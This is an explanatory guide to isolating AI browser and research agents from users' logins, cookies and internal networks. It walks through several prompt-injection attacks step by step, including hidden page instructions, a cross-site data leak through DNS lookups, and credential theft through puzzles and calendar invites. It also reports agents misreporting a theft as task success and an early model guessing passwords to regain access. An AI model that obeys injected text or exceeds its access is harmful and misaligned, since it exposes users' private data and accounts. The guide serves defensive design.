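# Isolating browser and research agents from saved logins, cookies and internal networks

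## How a web page can steal data through an agent, and which access makes it possible

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a user by reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating. A research agent searches and reads many sources, public or private, and writes up what it finds. Both run on a large language model and spend much of their time on pages that strangers wrote. If the model mistakes text on such a page for an instruction, the agent may act on it with whatever access its user has granted. That access can include email, saved passwords, private files and the internal network, meaning machines and services that the agent can reach from where it runs but that the public internet cannot. Isolation means withholding such access before the agent opens the page.

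### How an agent reads and acts

A browser agent works in a loop in which software shows a model the current page, the model picks an action, and the software performs it in the browser. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes two common ways to present the page, as a screenshot or as the accessibility tree, an outline of buttons, fields and labels that browsers keep for screen readers. In one example, a form field that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML becomes two entries in the tree. Vardanyan, who founded the browser-agent company FillApp, combines both methods. The model replies with a short command, such as to type certain words into element 39.

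Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* gives a typical request for auto browse, the agent feature in Chrome: the user wants the latest episode of a podcast downloaded through their YouTube account in time for a flight. The request contains no web address, so the model has to work out which site the user means, go there and click through to the file. The task also depends on the browser already being signed in, which creates the security risk.

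The attack on this loop is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a page, email or file for instructions and follows it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the attack works because the user's request and the page reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the model cannot reliably tell which part came from whom. Willison, a software developer, coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits the same mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The injected text can be invisible to a person. Vardanyan recounts how the security team at Brave, a browser maker, hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. When the user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarize the page, Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

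### Cookies, profiles and the same-origin policy

After a login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a token that the browser attaches to each later request to that site. The site treats whoever presents the cookie as the logged-in user and requires no password until the session ends. Each browser profile has its own cookies, history, saved passwords, extensions and site data. Someone who does everything in one profile therefore keeps the logins for their bank, mailbox and employer's tools in the same store.

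The same-origin policy normally keeps those sites apart. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, which browsers treat as one security unit. The policy stops scripts from one origin reading another origin's content, so a script on a recipe site cannot read the webmail in the next tab. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a post on an independent security blog, dates the rule to 1995 and notes that much of the industry's data protection relies on it.

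The same-origin policy restricts scripts inside a page, but an agent works across tabs, as a person does. It reads one site, then another, and remembers what it has read. Darinor reports that researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found four in which an injection on one page could make the agent read data from a different origin. In those four, the separation between a recipe site and the user's webmail depends on how well the model resists injected text.

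### One theft, step by step

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated how a web page can steal data through an agent. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the model, if it is hosted, and receive whatever enters the chat context. The browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers.

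Trouble comes from data crossing between zones, and Trail of Bits gives four crossings short names. INJECTION is outside text entering the chat context. CTX_IN is private data from a site entering the chat context, and CTX_OUT is data leaving the chat context in a request to the outside. REV_CTX_IN runs from the chat context back into a site or the browser's own records, as when an agent logs the user in somewhere. The cross-site leak needs only the first three:

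1. The user asks the agent to summarize a page. In the demonstration the page was a gist, a public text snippet on the code-hosting site GitHub. The only access in play so far is permission to read pages from the open web.
2. The attacker's text enters the chat context (INJECTION). It assures the model that all the pages in this session are local and trusted, then redefines a word: from now on, "summarize" means carrying out the steps listed below. No private data has moved, and the agent has used nothing beyond its ability to read.
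3. The agent opens a second site, one where the user has an account. The browser attaches the user's session cookie, because the browsers that Trail of Bits examined reuse the user's cookies for requests that the agent starts. The site answers with the signed-in page. The access that made this possible is the saved login.
4. The agent reads the user's name from the greeting on that page (CTX_IN). Here it relies on being allowed to read a private site in the same session in which it read a stranger's page.
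5. The agent composes a web address with the name placed in front of Wikipedia's domain, and opens it (CTX_OUT). No such site exists. But the browser has to look the address up in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and anyone who can watch unencrypted lookups learns the name. This step takes the freedom to request addresses that the agent has made up itself.

The attack goes through Wikipedia to get past a list of approved domains. Without such a list, the attacker can have the agent open an address on the attacker's own server, then read the name in that server's log.

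This example leaks only a name, but the same steps could leak an account balance or the text of a message. The attack depends on the cookie in step 3. Without it, the second site would have returned a login page, and steps 4 and 5 would have delivered nothing. Step 3 resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request with the victim's cookies attached. In that older attack, the same-origin policy usually keeps the attacker's script from reading the response. The version here is worse because the agent reads the response.

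Trail of Bits does not name the products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It also gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the leak is possible in real products but not how often an attack would succeed.

In one variant from the same work, the hostile page contained a login link of the kind sent by email. The agent opened it and silently signed the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. This variant, REV_CTX_IN, shows that an agent sharing the user's cookie store can write to it as well as read from it. In another variant, the researchers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent followed the instructions in it and collected contact names or snippets of other messages. The hostile text and the private data were on the same site, so a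 rule that kept origins apart would not have stopped the attack. The same is true of any signed-in service that displays other people's writing, such as a mailbox.

### Three conditions, and the Rule of Two

Willison's June 2025 essay describes the general pattern in terms that agent builders now widely borrow. This kind of theft requires a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. In the Trail of Bits leak, the saved login gave access to private data, the gist was the untrusted content, and the made-up address was the way to send data out. A single tool can provide all three. Willison cites a GitHub connector (a link that lets an agent read a private service through its programming interface). It could read public issues, which anyone may file, read private repositories, and open pull requests, which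 are proposed code changes that others can see.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule, and credits both Willison and a similarly named policy of the Chromium browser project. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
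- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session should be supervised rather than run autonomously, for instance by having a person approve its actions. Meta's [C] is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions that can do harm without leaking data, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

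The unit here is the session, which Meta defines as one context window, the text available to the model. An agent may also change its configuration mid-session if the change blocks the attack path. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open web with no private access, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems, with outside communication disabled from then on. An injection picked up on the open web would still be in the context, but it could no longer make the agent send anything out.

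Meta applies the rule to several imaginary products, two of which use the web. A travel assistant keeps [A] and [B] because it has to search for destinations and know the customer's details. Meta therefore limits [C] by requiring a person to confirm each booking and barring the agent from visiting addresses it constructed itself. A web research assistant keeps [A] and [C] because it fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses. It therefore gives up [B], running in a restrictive sandbox with no preloaded session data and receiving little private information beyond the user's prompt.

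### Why private data is usually the condition to remove

An agent for the open web can hardly avoid untrusted content, because its job is to read pages written by strangers. Restricting it to a short list of trusted sites would greatly limit its research and wouldn't reliably keep out untrusted text, since many trusted sites carry text from the public, as the Instagram case showed.

Outward communication is nearly as hard to block, because a web agent must send a request for every page it fetches, and the address in that request can hold data. Willison calls the ways to send data out almost limitless, including images that the browser loads and links that the user clicks. Filtering destinations offers limited protection. The made-up Wikipedia address got past a list of approved domains. Trail of Bits also smuggled data out through Google Search by combining it with very rare search terms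 and watching for them in Search Console, Google's tool for showing site owners which searches lead to their pages. Meta's rule for the travel assistant, which forbids addresses that the agent constructs itself, is much stricter, but an agent can still leak data through its choice of links. If an attacker can observe which of 16 permitted links a hijacked agent opens, each click can reveal four bits, which is slow but enough to leak a short password without many clicks.

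The remaining access to remove is private data. An agent loses little without it on a task that needs no account, and the protection does not depend on the model's judgement, because a browser cannot send a cookie it does not have. As a short-term fix, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance or a minimal sandboxed engine that cannot read or set the user's cookies, history or local storage. This prevents both CTX_IN from the user's accounts and REV_CTX_IN. The simplest version is a clean profile, which starts without any of the user's data. The agent can then no longer use services where the user is signed in. Asking the user to sign in again inside the agent's browser restores some of that access but is less convenient.

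Removing an agent's access to private data never removes all of it, because the user's own prompt is private data too. Meta advises telling users how the agent might share the prompt.

### What training and filters achieve

The alternative to isolation is to leave the logins in place and make the agent refuse injected instructions. Developers train models to do this, and add filters that scan incoming pages or outgoing actions. If these defenses worked every time, there would be much less reason to isolate agents.

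In June 2026, LayerX, a company that sells browser security, published a test of six agents: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. It built a web page with a puzzle, themed on the video game *BioShock*, that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once an agent had learned that "incorrect" moves won the game, the last stage sent it to another page to copy a code from a text box. That page redirected to a GitHub repository where the user was logged in, and the "code" was a set of login credentials for SSH, a protocol for controlling machines remotely. All six agents copied the credentials and handed them over. According to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, none flagged the theft, and afterwards they reported it as a completed objective.

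LayerX had notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and it lists their responses as follows:

| Vendor | Product | Report sent | Response, according to LayerX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
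| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

These findings are LayerX's own account. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported them with that caution and wrote that his magazine had asked each vendor about them. LayerX sells a product to counter this attack, the credentials were a harmless plaintext file in a controlled setup, and the report gives neither the number of attempts nor the model versions. The original tests were also run on agents from late 2025 and January 2026, which is a long time ago in this field. These limits don't change the role of the login. The puzzle persuaded the agent, but the open GitHub session gave it access to the credentials.

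Newer models do much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is unusually detailed on the point (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model). One of its tests is a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked across several models. The score is the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts:

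| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not stated | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not stated | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | not stated | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | not stated | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested the others through their public endpoints, which may have had some. It is also evaluating its competitors here, though on a benchmark it built with others.

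In a second test, which covered browsers directly, Anthropic placed attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) in 129 environments. It made sure the model always saw the attack and allowed ten attempts in each environment. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 31.5% and 81 environments. When Anthropic turned on what it calls auto mode, which combines probes that inspect incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

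The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an impressive result, but there are reasons not to give an agent access to a mailbox yet.

Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes would still be compatible (at the usual 95% confidence) with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of such environments. The sample is not random, because real attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. The card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. On the other hand, it says that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because real attackers normally get fewer tries and know less about the target.

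The zero also applies to only one product configuration, Anthropic's Cowork application with auto mode enabled. Someone who connects a model to their own browser software has only the model itself and whatever safeguards they add. A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. Of the browser attacks, 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards, while 0.93% succeeded against the smaller Sonnet 5. Anthropic has since issued a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Robustness may not carry over between models, so anyone choosing a model should check the card for that model.

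Other developers published less that readers could check. VentureBeat compared their documents as of May 2026 and found that OpenAI had published one prompt injection evaluation, which covered connectors and known attacks and reported a single score. Google had published none for Gemini 3.

The harder objection is scale, because an attacker can reach many agents by putting one text on a public page. If the 0.2% rate for a single attempt carried over to the open web, which is doubtful, the text would hijack about 20 of every 10,000 agents that read it. Willison raises the same objection to filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Vardanyan would not accept even a 1% success rate for attacks on an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems.

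OpenAI trains an automated attacker by reinforcement learning to find injections before outsiders do. One of the attacks it found was an email that led an agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive, when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it advised users to run the agent logged out whenever a task does not require their accounts. The later Opus 5 results weaken that pessimism somewhat, but the advice still holds, because a task that needs no login loses nothing when the agent is logged out.

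Another reason to put the barrier outside the model is that a model may overstep while pursuing its own user's request, even if it resists every stranger's instructions. Training against prompt injection doesn't address that. During an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare.

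### What a hijacked agent can still do

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can take but doesn't prevent the hijacking. An agent in a browser with no saved logins or cookies reads the same hostile pages with the same model, so it will follow injected instructions about as often.

For a research agent, the remaining harm can be serious because people intend to believe what it writes. Trail of Bits used a gist and a PDF to make agents claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, or recommend a fictitious company that supposedly cuts the cost of AI training a hundredfold. These attacks needed neither a login nor an outgoing request. One payload also hid the attack by making the agent describe the document as a text about butterflies if the user asked for a summary. Meta says its Rule of Two does not protect against misinformation in an agent's answer.

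Even when isolated, a hijacked agent can also leak whatever the user typed into the chat and misuse any site that accepts input from visitors without an account. The isolation is also software, which can have flaws of its own. Trail of Bits found that many browsers with built-in agents run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An injected instruction could send such an agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw, and an attacker who took over the browser that way would no longer be limited to what the agent was allowed to see.

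## Deciding which tasks need the user's accounts

Whoever sets up an agent should first list everything it can reach, which is usually more than they expect. A person who adds an agent to their everyday browser is thinking of the one site where they want help, but the agent also gets access to the rest of the profile.

### Listing what the agent can reach

It helps to make the list on the machine and in the browser profile where the agent will run. For example, an agent in a remote browser (one that runs on a provider's machine) can't open the user's files, but it may still have connectors and a memory of earlier chats.

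| Access | Where to look | Keep it only if the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cookies | The browser's list of sites with stored data | happens inside an account, and then only for that site |
| Saved passwords and autofill | Password, address and payment settings | has no safer way to sign in or fill in a form |
| Open tabs | The agent's window, plus tabs synced from other devices | concerns an open page whose address alone won't do |
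| History | The history page, including synced devices | is to find a page the user visited before |
| Extensions | The extensions page, with each one's permissions | depends on that extension |
| Local files | Folders the agent's software may open, including downloads | works on a particular file, and then only a copy of it |
| Environment variables | The command `env` on macOS or Linux, `set` at the Windows command prompt | needs a particular key |
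| Connectors | Connected apps in the agent's account settings | reads that service |
| Chat memory | Settings for memory and past chats | continues an earlier conversation |
| Internal addresses | The router page, intranet and local services, opened from the agent's machine | concerns an internal system |

Environment variables are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it, and developers often keep access keys in them.

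Some of these rows carry more risk than they appear to. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on five browser agents that used instructions planted in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media reported that one invitation took over an entire PC through Perplexity's Comet in about five seconds, because Comet could write to local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. The researchers also made Comet steal every password in a user's 1Password account. With Anthropic's Claude extension, they got into accounts protected by a second login step by having the agent wait for the one-time code to arrive by email. Giving an agent access to a mailbox on the list therefore also puts at risk every account that sends its codes or password resets there.

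The next step is to cross out every row that one task could do without. When in doubt, it is safer to cross the row out and run the task, because a missing permission soon causes a failure, whereas an unneeded one may go unnoticed until somebody steals something through it.

Withholding accounts that a task doesn't need helps even when nobody attacks, because an agent can't reveal information it never saw. *SPILLage* (2026) examines agents that reveal facts about their users through ordinary searches and clicks. In its model, the user makes a request, such as to find affordable glucose test strips on Amazon, and grants access to email, calendar and chat history. Only some of the information in those sources is relevant to the task, and an observer who watches the agent's actions may learn some of the rest.

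Scheduled tasks need their own list of accounts. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a scheduled routine in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs with every connected credential. A job that only collects the morning's news could therefore have access to the company's document store.

### Three groups of tasks

What survives the crossing-out decides how the agent should run.

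Tasks on public pages don't need the user's accounts. They can run in a clean browser profile or a remote browser, with connectors and memory off and the internal network blocked.

A task that uses one account needs only that account's login. The agent should get a fresh browser signed in to that site alone, with access that ends when the task does, and it shouldn't be free to browse elsewhere. The same applies to email tasks, but a mailbox mixes strangers' text with private messages, so the agent also needs limits on what it can send.

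The remaining tasks combine private data with the open web, which gives an attacker all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. For these tasks, one run reads the private material and a separate run reads the web.

The wording of a request matters too. OpenAI has advised users to stay logged out where possible since it launched Atlas in October 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote at the time that logged-in mode was most suitable for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart, he wrote, was generally safer than asking it to review the user's email and do whatever was needed. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised the logged-out mode but thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to almost any user. That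 is a good reason for whoever sets up the agent to sort recurring tasks in advance, so that users don't have to pick a mode every time.

Tasks that use the same login can differ in how much damage a mistake would do. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) compares tasks by privacy, the consequences of an error and whether the action can be undone. In the study, 20 university students, mostly new to delegating work to agents, did five everyday tasks with the agent OpenClaw. They often accepted imperfect output, but not unauthorized actions that other people could see or that couldn't be undone. Although the sample was small, the distinction is useful within the one-account group. For example, checking a delivery date and placing an order may use the same login, but only the order needs a person's approval.

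### An invented example: a purchasing analyst's week

Suppose that a purchasing analyst at a machinery manufacturer wants to give an agent 20 weekly tasks. The analyst and the tasks are invented.

| | Task | Account it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Compare list prices for bearings at five distributors | None |
| 2 | Record this week's copper and steel prices | None |
| 3 | Collect trade news about the ten largest suppliers | None |
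| 4 | Look up a new supplier in the company register | None |
| 5 | Check new suppliers against published sanctions lists | None |
| 6 | Download data sheets for parts under review | None |
| 7 | Find a replacement for a discontinued valve | None |
| 8 | Check recall notices for purchased components | None |
| 9 | Look up duty rates for imported parts | None |
| 10 | Check port delays and sailing schedules | None |
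| 11 | Confirm that a supplier's quality certificate is valid | None |
| 12 | Compare freight carriers' published surcharges | None |
| 13 | Read the firm's contract prices on a supplier's portal | Supplier portal |
| 14 | Download invoices from the same portal | Supplier portal |
| 15 | Check delivery dates of open orders | Purchasing system |
| 16 | Enter approved orders | Purchasing system |
| 17 | Summarize quotations that suppliers sent by email | Mailbox |
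| 18 | Compare last quarter's purchases with market prices | Purchasing system, plus the open web |
| 19 | Brief a negotiator from the contract and recent news | Document store, plus the open web |
| 20 | Find cheaper substitutes for parts in an unreleased product | Document store, plus the open web |

Twelve of the 20 tasks need no account, five need one, and three combine private data with the open web. In the analyst's everyday browser, the agent would have run the twelve while logged in to the mailbox, the portal and the purchasing system, even though those tasks take it to the most unfamiliar pages.

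Some tasks are hard to classify. If two of the five distributors in task 1 show prices only to registered customers, only those two need a login. Task 20 raises a different problem, because its search terms could reveal to a competitor what the firm is building.

### What people ask browser agents to do

Early users of Comet asked for more signed-in work than this analyst does. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified requests from a random sample of 100,000 people who used Comet's agent between July and October 2025. Productivity made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16%, shopping 10%, and careers and travel 7% each. The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises.

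The study doesn't report how many requests needed a login. Its finer categories allow a rough estimate, although the grouping in this table is not one that Yang and colleagues made:

| Where the work usually happens | Categories | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside an account | Documents and forms, account management, email, spreadsheets, professional networking, projects, calendars | 31% |
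| Varies by site or task | Courses, social media and messaging, programming, job applications, games, investments and banking, multimedia editing, music and podcasts | 36% |
| On public pages | Shopping, research, travel, videos, news, sports | 29% |
| Unclear | Other | 4% |

Course and social media requests, which together make up 20% of the total, usually require a login as well. If they all did, between 29% and 45% of requests could have run without an account. Some shopping and travel requests end in a transaction, but most don't. For example, 93% of the flight requests involved searching and only 9.5% involved booking.

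This estimate probably understates how much an agent can do logged out. The researchers counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted through a connector, which excludes ordinary web searches. They also left out incognito sessions and people who weren't signed in to Comet. But they left out enterprise customers too, whose work may depend more on company accounts.

The data also show which site the agent worked on but not whether it was signed in. Google's document editors, email services and LinkedIn together account for 33% of requests, but some LinkedIn profiles and shared documents are open to anyone. People who already have their logins in the browser will naturally ask for things that use them, so the data can't show what they would do with an isolated agent. The classifier matched the reference labels for these finer categories 83% of the time. The sample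 consists of early adopters, and five of the six authors work for Perplexity.

Newer evidence comes from a different product, Perplexity's Computer agent. Yang's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* describes how people used it between February and May 2026, mostly for research and for producing documents and other finished work. Only 7.9% of sessions called a connector, but this doesn't measure how many needed a login, because a session can reach private data in other ways. The study's comparison with Perplexity's search product also relies on requests that the same people sent to both in nearly identical words, which may leave out much of the private work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that studies of this kind focus on American platforms, and that there is little evidence on which environments agents can access.

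### When a site turns the agent away

Even public pages can be harder for an agent to use without the user's accounts. A clean browser profile looks like a first-time visitor, and a remote browser typically connects from a data centre, unlike most human customers. The site may refuse the request, require a login or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors. It may also return generic results because it has no record of the visitor's past purchases.

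Staying logged in wouldn't remove all of these obstacles, because sites can recognize agents by their behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use in online surveys, tested agents in February 2026 and found that the page registered the form entries by Perplexity's agent as pasted. Claude's agent identified itself as an AI agent in 33 of 35 cases. *FP-Agent* (2026) covers the fingerprinting of seven browsing agents, which means using their technical and behavioural traits to distinguish them from other visitors.

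Some site owners object to undisclosed agents. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity maintains that an assistant fetching a page for its user may ignore robots.txt, the file in which site owners list the pages crawlers should avoid, because it works like a human assistant.

Benchmarks give only a rough idea of how often agents fail on public sites. Vardanyan cites two 2024 results on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites. The original agent completed about 59% of the tasks, and the Browser Use framework completed a reported 89.1% of 586 tasks. The resulting failure rates, roughly 41% and 11%, don't separate blocked requests from the agents' own mistakes, and agents have improved a great deal since.

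A local trial is more informative. The user can run the public tasks in a clean profile for a week and note why each failure happened. If the results were too generic, the user can add the missing details, such as the country or currency, to the request. A person can solve an occasional CAPTCHA inside the isolated browser. If the site requires a login, the task belongs in the one-account group. Rerunning the task in the everyday profile is a tempting shortcut that gives the agent access to all the user's logins again.

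### Identifying the agent without logging in as the user

Some blocking happens because a site can't tell a legitimate agent from any other automated visitor. An agent can announce itself in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each request, but anyone can copy that line. Its operator can publish a list of network addresses, but addresses on rented cloud machines are hard to tie to one company. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose cryptographic signatures instead. Their scheme, known as Web Bot Auth, builds on RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests. It works like this:

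1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site, the times at which the signature was created and expires, and the address of the public key.
3. The request carries the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the public key in three separate headers.
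4. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides whether to admit, limit or block the agent. It can keep the key for later visits.

A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at that address. It doesn't authenticate the user, or show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized the request. If the signature covers only the site's name, someone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Signing the path and the type of request as well limits reuse to requests of the same type for the same path.

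OpenAI already uses the method. According to its help page for site owners, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the remote browser in ChatGPT Work signs its requests under chatgpt.com, and security services from Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel can verify them. At launch, that browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments, which made it suitable for the public group. Some similar products added sign-in later.

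Site owners don't have to admit signed agents, and a site that wants no agents can use the signature to block them more reliably. The specification is also unfinished. The current version is a working-group draft that Meunier and Major published on 1 September 2026.

Signing can reduce a small operator's privacy. A request signed under chatgpt.com identifies OpenAI, but if the analyst's employer ran its own agent and signed under its own domain, every distributor would know which firm was comparing prices. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative that lets sites admit agents and limit their traffic without tying a request to a particular sender.

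### Not using AI browsers at all

In December 2025 the analyst firm Gartner gave stricter advice in *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, telling companies' security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, the firm defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarize the current page and an agent that can carry out tasks on websites, including those that require a login.

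Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’* lists open tabs, browsing history and active web content among the data at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reported that Gartner also worried about prompt injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases and employees who let the agent complete their security training. Gartner expected that even understanding the risks would take years, and thought companies with little tolerance for risk might have to keep the ban for longer.

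The Zenity demonstrations, eight months later, support much of this. Of the five vendors, only Google patched everything the researchers reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or didn't consider them worth fixing. By then OpenAI had announced it was retiring Atlas.

But a ban is hard to apply consistently. Thurrott noted that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already met Gartner's definition, and that Google was adding an agent to Chrome. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. Employees who find agents useful may also run them on their own devices, which the company doesn't control.

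The stronger argument against a complete ban is that many of the dangers come from putting the agent in the browser where people keep their logins. The twelve public tasks in the invented example don't need that browser. Isolation would protect the credentials, tabs and history that worried Gartner, although the agent could still misread a page or send confidential text from a prompt to the company that runs the model. If an employer can't control which profile its staff use, the ban is the safer choice. Otherwise, the employer might block agents in everyday browsers and provide a separate, logged-out browser for public research.

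## Giving the agent a browser without the user's logins

The agent's separate browser can be a second profile on the user's laptop, a machine in a provider's data centre, or something in between. These designs differ in how much private data the agent can reach and in what persists from one task to the next.

### Six designs, from least to most separate

| Design | What the agent can still read | What remains after the task |
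| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension in the everyday profile | Every site where the user is signed in, open tabs and, with permission, history and local files | Everything, in the user's own profile |
| Logged-out mode of an AI browser | Public pages, plus any chat memory the product supplies | The chat and its memory; site data depends on the product |
| Clean profile on the same machine | Sites where someone has signed in inside that profile, and local files unless something blocks them | Cookies, logins, history and downloads |
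| Throwaway profile | The same, but only with logins made during the task | Downloads, saved output and the chat |
| Virtual machine | Whatever is inside it, plus any folders it shares with the real computer | Everything inside it, unless the user restores an earlier copy |
| Remote browser | The pages it opens, and any signed-in sessions the provider keeps for it | Whatever the provider keeps, which may include logins |

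A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk, running on the user's real one.

The Chrome extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how much access the first design involves. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change data on all websites, read the browsing history of all signed-in devices, manage downloads and communicate with other programs on the computer. Codex also asks the user before it uses each new website and every time before it reads the history. But Codex's own software enforces these limits, and Chrome would let the extension do more, so the limits may not hold if someone else takes control of the extension.

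A clean profile starts without the user's cookies, whereas a logged-out mode leaves them in the browser and relies on the product not to use them. Chrome stores each profile as a folder inside a larger data directory, as Chromium's *User Data Directory* explains, so a second profile sits beside the everyday one. Automation tools usually use a separate data directory. Either setup stops being clean if the user turns on browser sync, which can bring in passwords and extensions from other devices.

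The order in the table doesn't hold for every task. A remote browser that stays signed in to the user's mailbox exposes more than a throwaway profile on a laptop. None of the six designs affects connectors, because those belong to the agent's account and not to the browser. Even when ChatGPT's cloud browser worked only on public pages, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggested having it track a package using details from a connected email account.

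### How many attacks each design rules out

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, listed nine kinds of attack that a hostile page can carry out through a browser agent, with the access each one needs. Their list allows a count of the attacks that remain possible against each design:

| Design | Kinds of attack possible, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Extension in the user's browser | 9 |
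| Clean local browser, signed in during the task | 8 |
| Remote browser that keeps logins | 7 |
| Clean local browser, not signed in | 5 |
| Remote browser without logins | 4 |

Only the extension exposes the camera and microphone, because it inherits permissions that the user once gave to a site such as Google Meet. Signing in makes three attacks possible: reading private data, stealing credentials and acting as the user. If the browser runs locally, an attacker can also steal local files. The other four attacks need no special access and work against every design. They make the agent abandon its task, get stuck in a loop, go to another site or return false information.

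The researchers tested the attacks by building a travel website called City-Explorer, posting instructions there as visitors' comments, and asking agents to summarize the page. Do Browser, which runs as an extension, joined a video meeting with the camera on, sent the attacker a Facebook password that the browser had filled in, and posted a false confession of theft on Twitter. OpenOperator, a remote browser without saved logins, did less damage. It reloaded the page until it crashed.

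The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Current models resist injected text far better, but the counts in the table don't depend on the model, because they describe what an attacker can do once an agent has been fooled.

### Why a private window may not isolate an extension

A private window opens without the regular windows' cookies, and the browser deletes the private session's cookies when the last private window closes. But an agent that runs as an extension isn't necessarily confined to that window, so it may still have access to the user's logins in regular windows.

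Chrome keeps extensions out of private windows until the user allows them. Once allowed, an extension normally runs as a single process for both private and regular windows, and it can see tabs and open pages in both. An instruction that the agent reads in a private window could therefore send it to the user's mailbox in a regular one. An extension's developer can have Chrome run a separate copy for private windows, but the window doesn't show whether this is the case.

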